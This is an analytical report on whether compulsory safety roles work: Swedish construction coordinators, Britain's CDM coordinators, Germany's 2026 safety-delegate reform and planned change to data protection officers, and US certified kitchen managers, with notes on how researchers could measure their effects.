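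The accident rate rose in nine of the twelve subtrades. In railway construction it went from 4.0 to 22.6 accidents per 1,000 employees, and in bridges and tunnels from 4.9 to 24.4. It also rose in demolition, floor and wall covering, and house building. It fell only in plastering, water projects and road building. The researchers concluded that the new roles had no apparent effect on accident rates.

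This is weaker evidence against coordinators than it sounds. The trade figures start in the year of the change, so the study cannot show whether rates were already rising. Its only comparison with other countries is a chart of serious construction accidents in the fifteen older EU member states from 2008 to 2016. All fifteen, including Sweden, had to appoint coordinators, so the chart cannot show what would have happened without them.

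Changes in reporting could explain much of the rise. From December 2011, employers could report injuries online instead of on paper. From April 2012, injured workers received compensation from the first day of absence, which gave them a new reason to report minor injuries. The researchers point out both changes. Their figures fit this explanation: absences of up to two weeks became more common relative to longer ones in almost all the subtrades, starting around 2011 and 2012.

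As with data breaches, more complete reporting can hide a real improvement. If employers report 80% of minor accidents instead of 60%, the official rate rises by a fifth even if coordinators prevent one accident in ten.

Serious injuries are harder to leave unreported, so accidents causing long absences are a better measure than the total accident rate. In demolition, accidents causing more than two weeks' absence fell from 10.8 to 4.8 per 1,000 employees between 2009 and 2016, while the total rate rose slightly. Accidents causing long absences also fell in road building from 2014. The coordinators may not be the reason, since medical treatment, sick-pay rules and the type of work could all have changed, but demolition's total rate makes the trade's safety record look worse than it was.

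The economic cycle probably also pushed up the total rates, a factor the study does not discuss. Sweden was in recession in 2009, after the financial crisis, and every subtrade had more employees by 2016. Accident rates tend to rise in a boom, when firms hurry and take on inexperienced workers, and workers who are less afraid of losing their jobs may report more injuries. The rates would probably have risen over this period even if the law had stayed the same.

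None of these explanations easily accounts for the fivefold increases in railways and in bridges and tunnels. Six of the twelve subtrades had about 2,000 employees or fewer, and in a trade of 2,000 a rate of 4 means only eight accidents a year. A few big projects, or a change in which firms were counted in the trade, could change such a rate substantially.

Sweden already had coordination duties before 2009, so the study also measures a change in the wording of the rules. It has no figures on how many sites appointed a coordinator, how much time coordinators had or whether contractors listened to them. Earlier work by Almén and Larsson, cited in the study, found that coordinators had mixed experiences of the new roles in the early 2010s and that the rules needed to be clearer about formal competence. If many appointments changed little on site, we would expect no effect on accidents, but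 we could not infer from that what a well-supported coordinator can do.

A better test would start several years before 2009 and count only long absences. It would compare construction with Swedish manufacturing, which had the same new reporting system and compensation rules but no coordinators. If long absences fell faster in construction after 2009, coordinators would be a plausible cause, though differences in how the recession affected the two industries would leave some doubt.

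Sweden's figures did not show the improvement that lawmakers expected, but they are not enough to determine whether the post was useless or moderately useful. An earlier study of fifteen countries, which the Luleå researchers cite, found that Sweden's construction accident rate rose between 1995 and 2005, after the Directive took effect there. The same researchers found it almost impossible to link accident trends to any one regulation, because each country had so many safety initiatives at once.

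### Britain's coordinator

*The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* replaced Britain's first version of the post, the "planning supervisor", with a "CDM co-ordinator". Clients had to appoint one for projects expected to last more than 30 days or take more than 500 person-days. The regulations defined a client as somebody who commissions work in the course of a business, so a family that hired a builder for an extension did not need a coordinator. Much of the work of small building firms therefore fell outside the rule.

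HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, a survey under the older rules, found that complying cost no more than 2% of the project, or at most £4,000 on a £200,000 job. That figure covered everyone's duties, not just the coordinator's.

HSE then evaluated the 2007 regulations in a pilot and a main study. The pilot, *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, found evidence that the regulations were meeting three objectives and partly meeting two others. Some respondents doubted that the regulations were reducing bureaucracy, bringing project teams together or improving checks on the competence of the people clients appointed. The main study, *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, used data collected in 2010 to assess how far the regulations met their objectives and what they cost.

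Construction Law's *CDM is money well spent* reports that respondents thought design, management and site practices had all improved since 2006. They acknowledged that the regulations had cost the industry money but considered it well spent. The reported improvement in design is encouraging, since a coordinator is supposed to influence design, but the respondents worked under the rules and were partly judging their own performance. HRreview's *CDM Regs require clearer ACoP says construction sector* adds that industry practice strongly influenced how firms applied the regulations, so practices may have improved for reasons other than the new post.

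Late appointment of coordinators was a known weakness. *Recession has made CDM clients king* (2012), a blog post on the evaluation, reports that the recession strengthened clients' bargaining position, and gives work starting without a coordinator as a possible result. It also reports that the regulations had done little to cut paperwork. The post is only a summary, but the effect on appointments is plausible because a builder who is short of work is unlikely to turn down a job for lack of a coordinator.

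Appointing a coordinator late loses most of the benefit of having one. Suppose an architect places air-conditioning units beside the unprotected edge of a roof. A coordinator who sees the drawings early can ask the architect to move the units so that nobody has to maintain them near the edge, but one who arrives with the builders can ask only for a guardrail. Likewise, if the recruitment agency appoints an AI overseer after it has bought and set up its ranking tool, the overseer has missed the best chance to change it.

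The coordinator seems to have worked best where the client cared about safety. HSE's *London 2012* studied nine construction projects for the Olympic Games through interviews with clients' representatives, designers, coordinators and contractors. It concluded that the client significantly affected health and safety, and that early and continuing planning and coordination were crucial. The Olympic client was a public body with a large budget and intense public scrutiny. A shopkeeper who has a storeroom built has neither the budget nor the scrutiny, and may not know that the duty exists.

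Britain abolished the CDM coordinator in April 2015. New regulations gave the design-stage work to a "principal designer", who must be a designer with control over planning the project, while a "principal contractor" coordinates safety during construction. The client must appoint both for any project, however small, that will involve more than one contractor. The rules now also cover work for homeowners, but normally pass the homeowner's duties to the contractor. A small builder who brings in an electrician and a plumber may therefore have coordination duties that did not exist on such a job before.

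Under both the 2007 and the 2015 rules, a business client who leaves a required role unfilled takes on its duties. This closes a legal gap but does not give the client the skills for the job.

The 2015 change gave the safety role more authority but less independence. A separate coordinator could criticise the architect's drawings but had to persuade the architect to alter them. A principal designer can alter the drawings directly but may be judging their own work, a conflict that the GDPR forbids for data protection officers. Because the change applied to every project in the country at once, a comparison of accidents before and after 2015 would have the same difficulties as the Swedish study, and would not easily show which arrangement protects workers better.

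## Germany's move to drop compulsory posts in small firms

Germany has removed a compulsory post from many small firms and may soon remove a second, whereas Britain replaced its construction coordinator with another compulsory role. Since 29 May 2026, German firms with 21 to 49 staff have needed a safety delegate (*Sicherheitsbeauftragter*) only if their work is especially hazardous. A draft law would also end Germany's national rule on data protection officers from 2028.

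### What a safety delegate does

A safety delegate is an employee who, alongside their normal job, helps the employer prevent accidents. The delegate points out hazards and checks that the required guards and protective equipment are in place and that colleagues use them properly. The employer chooses the delegate and must involve the works council if there is one.

Delegates cannot give orders and are not liable for how they do the job, as the employers' confederation BDA points out in *Reform der Sicherheitsbeauftragten schafft Einklang von bürokratischem Aufwand und Sicherheit* (2026). Employers may not penalise them for doing the job. If a delegate in a joinery firm with 30 staff sees that a colleague has taken the guard off a saw, for example, she can tell the foreman and ask the colleague to put it back, but she cannot order him to.

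Training is voluntary. BG BAU, the construction industry's accident insurer, offers a free basic course of 16 teaching units, according to its written evidence for a parliamentary hearing on the reform (*Zusammenstellung der schriftlichen Stellungnahmen*, Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

German firms with even one employee must also have a trained safety specialist, in-house or external. The reform did not change that duty, so it concerns only what a lay overseer adds where a professional one is already required.

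### What changed in May 2026

The new rule is in *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2748 zu Notfallverfahren* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), a law mostly about emergency procedures for gas appliances and protective equipment.

| Staff | Until 28 May 2026 | Since 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | No general duty | No general duty |
| 21 to 49 | At least one delegate | One delegate, only if there is a special hazard |
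| 50 to 249 | As many as hazards and staff numbers require | One is enough if there is no special hazard |
| 250 or more | As many as hazards and staff numbers require | Unchanged |

Accident insurers can order a firm of any size to appoint a delegate if there is a special hazard. Employers who fail to make a compulsory appointment now risk a fine of up to €10,000.

The Bundestag's labour committee explained the new threshold of 50 employees in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2026). The committee could find no reason for the old threshold of 20, which dated from 1963. It took the new figure from the EU's definition of a small firm, which is unrelated to accidents.

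An earlier draft would have required a delegate in any firm with a special hazard, even if the firm had only one employee. BG BAU reported that insurers expected this to create about 290,000 extra delegates in firms with up to 20 staff, more than twice as many as the reform was meant to remove. DGUV, the umbrella body of the accident insurers, proposed in *Entwurf einer Formulierungshilfe für einen Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen CDU/CSU und SPD* (2026) that the rule apply only to firms with more than 20 staff. Parliament adopted that wording.

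### Who decides what is especially hazardous

The law does not define a special hazard. Employers use their risk assessment to decide whether one exists, although insurers may set criteria later. The committee suggested that employers could look at how many accidents the firm has had. DGUV had already objected that accident numbers in very small firms are largely due to chance.

The objection also holds for somewhat larger firms. Germany had 20.61 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to ASU's *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025). At that rate, a firm with 30 full-time staff would average 0.62 accidents a year and have a 54% chance of no accidents in a given year. A firm of the same size with twice the accident rate would still have a 29% chance, so its owner could easily mistake a lucky year for evidence that the firm is safe.

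An owner who overlooks hazards will also tend to decide that the firm needs no delegate, although that firm may need one most. BG BAU wanted employers to be required to record their reasoning so that inspectors could check it, but the law leaves this optional. The AI Act avoids much of this problem because Annex III lists the high-risk uses, so the recruitment agency can look up whether hiring is on the list instead of judging how dangerous its ranking tool is.

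### The arguments and the evidence

The committee held its hearing on 2 March 2026 and invited the BDA, the union confederation DGB, the metalworkers' union IG Metall, BG BAU, the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) and one individual expert. DGUV and VDSI, the association of safety professionals, were not witnesses but argued their case in separate papers. The witnesses' written statements respond to the earlier draft.

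The BDA wanted to exempt every firm with fewer than 50 staff. It argued that small firms solve problems informally, that a delegate adds little there, and that employers cannot reliably tell a special hazard from an ordinary one. Its hearing statement contains no accident figures but gives three examples, including a firm with two employees in which one would have to remind the other to work safely. All three firms have fewer than 20 staff, so the examples count against the extension that parliament dropped. Of the BDA's arguments, only the difficulty of telling special hazards from ordinary ones applies equally to a firm with 30 staff.

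The DGB replied that a fixed threshold is easier to follow than a rule based on an undefined hazard. It also argued that small firms often lack other safety experts, and that the government had counted the cost of delegates but left out the harm they prevent. It warned against relying on risk assessments alone, citing a national survey in which 97% of firms had a delegate and the share with a complete risk assessment had fallen to 10%. These figures also suggest that having a delegate does little to get risk assessments finished, though this is not a delegate's main task.

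IG Metall pointed out that the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to review how well safety instruments work. As far as the union knew, nobody had done this for delegates.

The insurer BG BAU offered the most specific account of when a delegate helps. In the smallest building firms, the owner is usually on site and can see what is going wrong. Once a firm works on several sites, the owner can't be at all of them, and a delegate who is there can speak up. BG BAU showed that construction's accident rate is 2.17 times the average for commercial firms, but it did not show that delegates reduce that rate.

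BAuA reviewed the research and found support for other measures. Firms with full support from safety specialists and company doctors carry out more and better risk assessments, though careful firms may also be more likely to arrange full support. The share of firms with fewer than 50 staff that train the owner and call in specialists when needed rose from about 15% in 2015 to well over 40% in 2024. BAuA cited no comparable study of delegates. It considered them suitable for small firms with shift work or scattered sites, and recommended that researchers evaluate the reform and that the government create the data needed to do so.

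DGUV thought that, because the owner is involved in the work, extra delegates would not improve safety in firms with up to 20 staff. VDSI (2025) accepted the reform for low-hazard firms with up to 49 staff, but opposed a blanket cut and asked for independent research. Both have an interest in the outcome, since DGUV's members train delegates and VDSI's members work with them, yet both accepted that some firms can do without a delegate.

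None of these statements compares accidents in similar firms with and without a delegate. Hasselhorn (2026), in *Gesundheitsgerechtes Arbeiten*, claims that experience proves delegates effective, but cites a DGUV survey that asked delegates how effective their own work was. As with data protection officers, this is weak evidence.

### What the saving amounts to

The labour ministry expected 123,000 fewer delegates and savings of about €135 million a year, according to the BDA's *An Important First Step Towards Effective Reduction of Bureaucracy* (2026). That reduction would be almost a fifth of the roughly 670,000 delegates in Germany, a total that the construction union IG BAU (2025) attributes to DGUV. But BG BAU thinks a reliable total is impossible because employers do not have to report appointments to their insurer.

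The ministry's estimate is for its October 2025 plan. According to the BDA, that plan raised the threshold without exceptions, so the final law will probably save less.

Dropping the post saves about €1,100 per delegate per year, nearly all of it paid working time. At an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour, that is 27 hours, or about half an hour a week. If a delegate in a 30-person firm prevents 5% of accidents, that is 0.03 accidents a year, and the firm spends about €35,500 per accident prevented. If the delegate prevents 25%, the figure falls to about €7,100. Whether the post is worth its cost therefore depends largely on the share of accidents a delegate prevents, which nobody in the debate had measured. The calculation also leaves out work-related illness, which the DGB considers a large part of the problem.

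### How researchers could measure the effect

The reform is a good opportunity to test whether the posts affect accident rates, because it changed the duty for one size of firm at a known date. But the national accident rate fell by 2.3% in 2024, so without a comparison group, two years of similar decline could hide a 5% increase caused by the reform.

Researchers would therefore compare the change in firms with 21 to 49 staff with the change in larger firms. Suppose the accident rate falls by 2% in the smaller firms and by 5% in the larger ones. The smaller firms' rate is then about 3% higher than if they had followed the larger firms' trend (0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03). Differences in how careful firms are do not distort this comparison as long as the mix of careful and careless firms in each group stays the same.

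The study needs accident counts for both groups before and after the reform, four in total. A count of 12,500 varies by chance by about its square root, 112, or 0.9%. Combining four such counts doubles the uncertainty to 1.8%. Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if it is about 2.8 times that uncertainty, which is 5%.

Detecting a 5% change therefore requires about 12,500 accidents in each of the four counts. Firms with 30 staff average 0.62 accidents a year, so a study would need to follow about 20,300 of them for a year before the reform and as many for a year after it. For larger firms with 100 staff, about 6,100 would be enough.

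| Change in accidents | Accidents needed per count | 30-person firms needed, average rate (20.61) | 30-person firms needed, low-hazard rate (14.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,100 | 5,100 | 7,500 |
| 5% | 12,500 | 20,300 | 29,900 |
| 2.5% | 50,200 | 81,000 | 119,000 |

The last column uses the 2025 accident rate for health and welfare services from BGW (2026), the accident insurer for that sector. This column matters because the duty has ended only in firms without special hazards, which will usually have fewer accidents. All these numbers are minimums, since accidents vary more from year to year than they would by chance alone.

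The smaller samples look feasible. Hasselhorn counts about 390,000 German firms with 10 to 49 staff. Only some of these have more than 20, but the insurers already receive accident reports from all of them.

The bottom row may be the realistic one, because some firms never appointed a delegate, others will keep theirs, and those with special hazards must still have one. If only half the firms drop their delegate and accidents rise 5% in those firms, the average rise is 2.5%, and the study needs data on four times as many accidents as it would if every firm dropped its delegate. Insurers don't record appointments, so researchers would have to survey a sample of firms to learn how many had dropped their delegate.

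Firms with 50 to 249 staff are also an imperfect comparison group, because many of them may now reduce their delegates to one. If that causes accidents too, the study will understate the effect in small firms. Firms with 10 to 20 staff, which had no general duty before or after the change, could serve as a second comparison group. The finding would be much more convincing if both comparisons gave similar results.

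The ministry announced its plan in October 2025, so some firms may have dropped their delegate early, and 2026 is a mixed year. Comparing 2024 with 2027 and 2028 would be cleaner, and figures from before 2024 would show whether the groups had been following the same trend.

Firms without a delegate may also report fewer minor accidents, which would make the reform look safer than it is, and serious accidents are too rare to be a good substitute measure. In 2025, 9,690 of 730,598 reportable work accidents led to a new accident pension, according to *Sicherheit und Gesundheit als Resilienzfaktor* (Pappelbaum, 2026). At that ratio, detecting a 5% change in serious accidents would take about 1.5 million firms with 30 staff, far more than Germany has. Researchers could use serious accidents only to rule out a very large increase.

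### Data protection officers from 2028

The second change is still a draft. On 27 November 2026 the interior ministry proposed ending, from 1 January 2028, Germany's own duty to appoint a data protection officer. According to *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), on the blog de lege data, the proposal is in a bill on administrative procedure, and the ministry's announcement of the bill did not mention it.

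The draft would abolish the rule for firms where at least 20 people constantly process personal data by computer. It would also abolish two duties that apply regardless of headcount, one for firms that trade in personal data or do market research and one for firms whose use of data requires an impact assessment.

Ending the impact assessment rule could matter more to small firms that use AI than ending the 20-person threshold. If the recruitment agency were in Germany, its ranking tool would probably require an impact assessment, so the agency would need an officer now despite having only nine staff. From 2028 it would need one only if the GDPR itself required it, which is unlikely for an agency that does not monitor people on a large scale. The AI Act's duty to appoint an overseer for hiring tools begins a month earlier, on 2 December 2027. The agency could therefore replace its legally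 protected officer with an overseer who lacks legal protection.

The agency would still have to keep records of its data use, report breaches, answer applicants' requests and carry out the impact assessment, and in practice this work would fall to the owner. According to the blog, many firms will wrongly conclude that without an officer they have no data protection duties.

Firms could still appoint an officer voluntarily, and the GDPR's rules, including its protections for officers, would then apply in full. But Germany's stronger protection against dismissal would cover only officers whose appointment EU law requires. The draft has no transitional rule, so an employee appointed because of the 20-person threshold would lose that stronger protection as soon as the change took effect.

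If the draft becomes law, researchers could send firms test requests for personal data before and after 2028. The authorities hold officers' contact details, so it would be easier to see which firms had dropped the post than it is with safety delegates. The 20-person threshold is harder to use, because outsiders can't see how many employees constantly process data. Researchers would have to send the first requests in 2027, since nobody could find out later how well the firms had answered while they still had an officer.

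## Certified kitchen managers in restaurants

Nobody in the German debate had compared accidents in similar firms with and without a delegate. American researchers have made similar comparisons for certified kitchen managers in restaurants.

Restaurants suit such research unusually well. Most are small workplaces. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) reports 844,000 commercial food establishments in the United States, and the restaurant trade association put the industry's workforce at 12.2 million in 2005, or roughly 14 people per establishment. Certified managers must pass an exam, so all of them have shown some expertise at least once. Inspectors visit regularly and record what they find, so researchers need not rely on managers' own accounts. Health departments also count outbreaks of food poisoning, the harm that the role should prevent.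 But many restaurants with 14 staff belong to chains, whose head offices may employ their own food safety specialists.

### The certificate and the rule

According to *Kitchen Manager Certification* (2024), a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, a certified kitchen manager is an employee with management responsibility who has passed a food safety test. Most take a course first. Online certification costs about $179.

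The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the Food Code, a set of model rules that states can adopt in full, in part or not at all. *State-Mandated Food Safety Certification Requirements For Restaurants* (Schilling, O'Connor and Hendrickson, 2003) found that 16 states had some certification requirement in 2002.

According to CDC, the 2013 edition of the model Food Code required at least one employee to be certified. The 2017 and 2022 editions require the person in charge to be certified, according to Food Safety Magazine, and the Code calls for a person in charge to be on the premises whenever the restaurant is open. Under the older rule, a restaurant could comply even when its only certified employee was absent.

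A family restaurant that opens twelve hours a day, seven days a week, needs at least two certified people, because a manager who works 45 of those 84 hours is absent for the other 39. The second certificate is cheap, but in a restaurant with six staff there may be nobody else who wants the responsibility. The newer rule also prevents restaurants from sharing an officer, because a consultant with 40 clients cannot be in charge of 40 kitchens at once.

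The AI Act requires training for overseers but no exam. It does not specify whether an overseer must be available whenever the system is in use. If the recruitment agency names only its office manager as overseer, nobody oversees the ranking tool while she is on holiday.

### Restaurants with and without an outbreak

According to CDC, about 800 food poisoning outbreaks are recorded each year, most of them linked to restaurants. Fewer than one restaurant in a thousand therefore has a recorded outbreak in a given year, so researchers who followed ordinary restaurants until enough of them had outbreaks would need a very large sample. They can instead compare restaurants that have had an outbreak with restaurants that have not, and check how many in each group had a certified manager.

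Hedberg, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic Environmental Evaluations To Identify Food Safety Differences*, compared 22 restaurants that had had an outbreak with 347 that had not, across eight states in 2002 and 2003. Seven of the outbreak restaurants (32%) had a certified manager, compared with 243 of the others (71%). The odds of having a certified manager were about 0.5 to 1 in outbreak restaurants and 2.4 to 1 in the rest. Because outbreaks are rare, this fivefold gap suggests that restaurants with a certified manager had about a fifth of the risk of those without one. The estimate is rough because there were so few outbreaks, and the true figure could plausibly lie between a tenth and a half.

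About half of the restaurants in each group belonged to a chain, more than 90% of each group trained their food workers, and the two groups served similar numbers of meals. Size and chain ownership therefore do not explain the gap.

The way the researchers chose the comparison restaurants probably exaggerated the difference between the two groups. A restaurant qualified only if it had had no known outbreak in the past three years and no complaint of food-related illness in the past year, so the comparison group was cleaner than the average restaurant. The specialists also had time to evaluate only 22 of the 107 restaurant outbreaks in the study area.

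Differences between states may have added to the gap. Each state was to supply 50 comparison restaurants, but the number of outbreaks it evaluated ranged from none to six. Suppose certification has no effect, and 90% of restaurants in one state and 50% in another have a certified manager. With 50 comparison restaurants from each state, 70% of the comparison group would have one. If one outbreak came from the first state and five from the second, we would expect only 57% of the outbreak restaurants to have one. Hedberg and colleagues had too few outbreaks to adjust for such differences, though differences between states alone could hardly have brought the share in outbreak restaurants down to 32%.

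The researchers also looked at how certified managers might prevent outbreaks. Workers who touch ready-to-eat food with bare hands can spread norovirus, a vomiting bug that caused 42% of the restaurant outbreaks. Bare-hand contact contributed to 7 of the 15 outbreaks in restaurants without a certified manager and to none of the 7 in restaurants with one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

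Other details are weaker evidence than they look. CDC's *Outbreaks and Certified Managers*, a summary of the study, states that 100% of outbreaks of *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium that multiplies in food kept too warm, occurred in restaurants without a certified manager, but there were only three such outbreaks. Since 15 of the 22 outbreak restaurants had no certified manager, all three would occur in restaurants without one about 30% of the time by chance.

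Certified managers made no detectable difference to the most common cause of restaurant outbreaks, an infected worker handling food. Investigators identified this cause in 65% of outbreaks (3 of 5 with a certified manager and 10 of 15 without). Five restaurants are too few to rule out an effect, but a lack of sick pay is a plausible reason for not finding one. Most of the restaurants required sick workers to stay away but did not pay them for doing so, which gives a cook who needs the wages a reason to hide an illness. A kitchen manager can send a cook home but usually has no authority to introduce sick pay.

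CDC nevertheless used the 2006 result to support certified managers in a letter to the Conference for Food Protection, which advises the FDA on food rules. CDC's *Norovirus Outbreaks and Restaurant Practices* later found that norovirus outbreaks were smaller in restaurants with at least one certified manager. These managers may have contained the outbreaks, for example by having the kitchen disinfected, or they may have been more likely to report small outbreaks that other restaurants would have missed.

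### Managers sent on a course in Boston

Cotterchio, Gunn and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of a Manager Training Program on Sanitary Conditions in Restaurants*, followed the same restaurants over time. From 1988, Boston offered managers a 15-hour course with a written exam. The city required managers to attend if inspectors had suspended their restaurant's licence over an immediate danger to health or health officials had traced illness to the restaurant. Others could volunteer.

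The researchers compared routine inspection scores (out of 100) for 23 restaurants whose managers had to attend, 31 whose managers volunteered and 40 that sent nobody. The inspectors did not know which group a restaurant was in. About 38% of the restaurants had fewer than 50 seats.

| Group | Restaurants | Score before | Score one year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered to attend | 23 | 66 | about 81 | +14.7 |
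| Volunteered | 31 | 74 | about 82 | +7.5 |
| Sent nobody | 40 | 77 | about 81 | about +4 |

Cotterchio and colleagues describe the untrained group's scores as fairly constant. The last row is inferred from the average for all 94 restaurants, which rose from 73 to 81, more than the gains in the two trained groups can explain. If the untrained restaurants improved by about 4 points anyway, the course added about 11 points for the restaurants that the city ordered to attend and 3 or 4 for the volunteers. The volunteers' gain was not statistically significant by the researchers' own standard.

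All three groups ended up with nearly the same score. The course may have helped the worst restaurants catch up, but the city picked those restaurants just after something had gone badly wrong, so regression to the mean would have raised their scores anyway. The threat of closure also gave them a reason to improve. Three of the 23 closed during the second year, which removed some restaurants that might have scored badly.

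The results for individual violations are similar. Among restaurants ordered to attend the course, the share where inspectors found poor handwashing and hygiene fell from 30% before the course to 9% a year later, but it also fell from 18% to 8% among restaurants that sent nobody. The results for food kept at the wrong temperature are more favourable to the course. The share with this violation fell from 48% to 17% among restaurants ordered to attend and stayed at 20% among those that sent nobody.

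The gains lasted for two years, which is encouraging because the city trained only one manager per restaurant. The researchers could not tell whether those managers still worked at the restaurants. If some had left, either the restaurants had kept up the managers' habits or something other than the manager had caused the improvement.

Earlier studies cited by Cotterchio and colleagues give reason for caution. Two found better scores after training but had no comparison group, and in three others scores rose whether or not managers had trained.

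### Where the certificate made a difference in Toledo

*Effect of a Manager Training and Certification Program on Food Safety* (Kassa, Silverman and Baroudi, 2010) examined 1,034 inspections of 605 restaurants and institutional kitchens, such as those in schools and nursing homes, in and around Toledo, Ohio. Places with a certified employee averaged 1.75 critical violations (the kind most likely to make people ill) per inspection, 16% fewer than the 2.08 elsewhere. But they had slightly more minor violations, so the totals were almost identical, at 5.73 and 5.67.

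There is no obvious reason a certificate would make a kitchen worse at minor matters. Kassa and colleagues suggest that certified managers may concentrate on the serious hazards, which would be a sensible use of limited time. They also suspect that inspectors who find few serious faults look harder for small ones, to feel they have been thorough. If so, inspection totals partly depend on how hard the inspector looked.

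The benefit of having a certified employee appeared only in independent restaurants and those with few branches. Large chains and institutional kitchens had fewer violations whether or not they had one. This is the most relevant result for small organisations, because it suggests that a named person helps most where no head office supplies procedures. But selection could produce the same pattern, because the owner of an independent restaurant decides whether to pay for a certificate, whereas a chain's head office may decide for all its outlets, however well each is run.

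### Holding a certificate and being in the kitchen

Researchers have used "having a certified manager" to mean different things.

| Study | What counted as having a certified manager |
|---|---|
| Hedberg and colleagues | The restaurant had one on its staff |
| Cotterchio and colleagues | One manager had passed the course, even if that person had since left |
| Kassa and colleagues | At least one employee had a certificate, occasionally a chef or food handler |
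| Penne and colleagues | One was present when the inspector called |

*Certified kitchen managers* (Penne, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) analysed 8,338 inspections of 4,461 Iowa restaurants from 2005 and 2006, adjusting for other features of the restaurants. When a certified manager was present, inspectors were less likely to find a critical violation in staff hygiene, in the sourcing and handling of food, and in facilities and equipment. The evidence was weaker for dishwashing and other operations. There was no difference in plumbing or in time and temperature control overall, although hot food was more often hot enough.

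A manager who is present can tell a cook to wash her hands, so the result for staff hygiene is consistent with the manager's presence making a difference. But nobody can replace a broken sink during an inspection, so the better facilities and equipment must have an earlier cause, such as the manager's previous work or an owner who spends money on the kitchen.

The Iowa study does not separate the two effects because its comparison group includes both restaurants with no certified manager and restaurants whose certified manager was off duty. In the family restaurant, an inspector who came at a random moment during opening hours would miss the manager 46% of the time. If a certified manager improves the kitchen even when away, counting restaurants with an off-duty manager as having none understates the benefit of certification.

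To separate the effect of appointing a certified manager from the effect of having one present, researchers would need to sort inspections by whether the restaurant had no certified manager, one who was off duty or one who was present. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the appointment alone. Comparing inspections of the same restaurant with and without its manager present would show what presence adds, and would also remove most of the selection effect.

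Food Safety News' *Research Shows Food Safety Managers Have Impact* (2010) reports on FDA research with the same ambiguity. An FDA deputy commissioner found it "quite clear" that having a certified manager "on the job makes a difference". This could mean employing a manager or having one in the kitchen at the time, and the cost to a small restaurant depends on which one makes the difference.

### Clean to the eye

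Inspection scores are useful only if they reflect the risk of illness. An earlier Toledo study, which Kassa and colleagues summarise, compared restaurants with and without certified managers. Inspectors gave significantly higher visual inspection scores to the restaurants with certified managers, but tests for faecal bacteria on surfaces that touch food showed no significant difference. A certified manager may know what inspectors look for and provide it without making the food any safer.

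One laboratory comparison in one city is not conclusive, since bacteria on a worktop vary from hour to hour, but British research points the same way. *A Review of Food Safety Interventions and Evaluation in Food Service Establishments* (Lee, 2013) cites two British studies that found no significant link between visual inspections and laboratory results.

Jones and colleagues compared inspection scores with outbreaks in Tennessee. Among 167,574 inspections, restaurants that had an outbreak had scored no worse on average than those without one. None of the 12 violations that inspectors cited most often was critical. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, a gap wider than the whole improvement in Boston. However, Boston's inspectors rotated between districts, which would have evened out some of the differences between inspectors.

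Hedberg and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study in which restaurants with outbreaks had scored lower on inspections than similar restaurants without them, and faulty temperature control was the violation most strongly linked to outbreaks. This makes the Iowa results less reassuring, because CDC's *Certification and Critical Violations* reports that having a certified manager there made no difference to how restaurants cooled, chilled, cooked or reheated food. Certified managers did better on things that were easy to see, but mostly no better on those that need a thermometer and a record of when the food left the fridge.

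### How much certified managers know

A certification exam measures what a manager knows on the day they take it. In 2012, Brown, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Restaurant Manager and Worker Food Safety Certification and Knowledge*, gave a ten-question test to 387 managers in six parts of the United States, four of which required certification. Almost 80% of the managers said they had ever been certified, and 71% had a current certificate. Only 55% passed the test, which required at least eight correct answers.

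Even if every manager who passed was certified, nearly a third of the certified managers must have failed. Certified managers were still more likely than others to pass after the researchers adjusted for experience, language and type of restaurant, but certification did not guarantee that a manager could recognise a hazard.

Managers did worse if they worked in independent restaurants or restaurants with 50 seats or fewer, had less than two years' experience, or did not speak English as their first language. The study excluded anyone who could not be interviewed in English. Small restaurants, where Kassa and colleagues found the benefit of certification, therefore tend to have less knowledgeable managers. Only 44% of the managers invited took part, and those who were unsure of their knowledge probably declined more often, so the true pass rate may be lower.

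The researchers also asked 365 food workers eight questions, and 52% passed. Workers were more likely to pass if their manager had passed. This is some evidence that a manager's expertise is linked to what other staff know, which the manager must influence to prevent most outbreaks. But the managers chose which worker the researchers interviewed, and knowledgeable managers may have been better at picking knowledgeable workers.

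Lee's review found that training kitchen managers seems to improve compliance at inspections, whereas compulsory training for all food handlers produced no significant improvement. This favours making one person responsible over giving everyone a little training, though the studies behind the two findings differ in many ways.

### Before and after a mandate

Studying a state's certification mandate should be more informative than comparing restaurants that chose for themselves whether to certify, because a mandate applies to careless restaurants as well as careful ones. Hammond and colleagues studied Florida before and after it made food safety training compulsory. According to Kassa and colleagues, the number of outbreaks traced to restaurants' practices fell significantly, but violations rose significantly in 59% of the categories of cause. The study had no comparison state and evaluated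 the training of food workers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a named manager.

More recently, the CDC reported lower rates of norovirus outbreaks in states that had adopted key provisions of the Food Code, including the one on certified managers. But these states had also adopted rules on sick workers and bare-hand contact, so certification may have contributed little. The researchers recorded which states had adopted the rules by March 2020, so the comparison does not show whether outbreaks fell after adoption or were already lower.

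States also differ in how well they detect outbreaks. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent*, surveyed local agencies and had to allow for how each agency tracks customers' complaints, because this affects how many outbreaks it detects. Better detection can hide a real fall in outbreaks, as it can with data breaches.

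States adopted the rule at different times, so researchers could compare trends in adopting states and other states, as they could with German firms of different sizes. If restaurants have about ten recorded outbreaks per state each year, ten adopting states would have about 500 in the five years before the mandate. With similar numbers afterwards and in ten comparison states, the study could reliably detect a fall of about 25%. That would be enough to test the claim that certification cuts the risk by four-fifths, even though many restaurants would already have had a certified manager. If the mandate raised the share of restaurants with one from 50% to 90%, a four-fifths reduction in risk would cut outbreaks by just over half.

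### How far selection could explain the results

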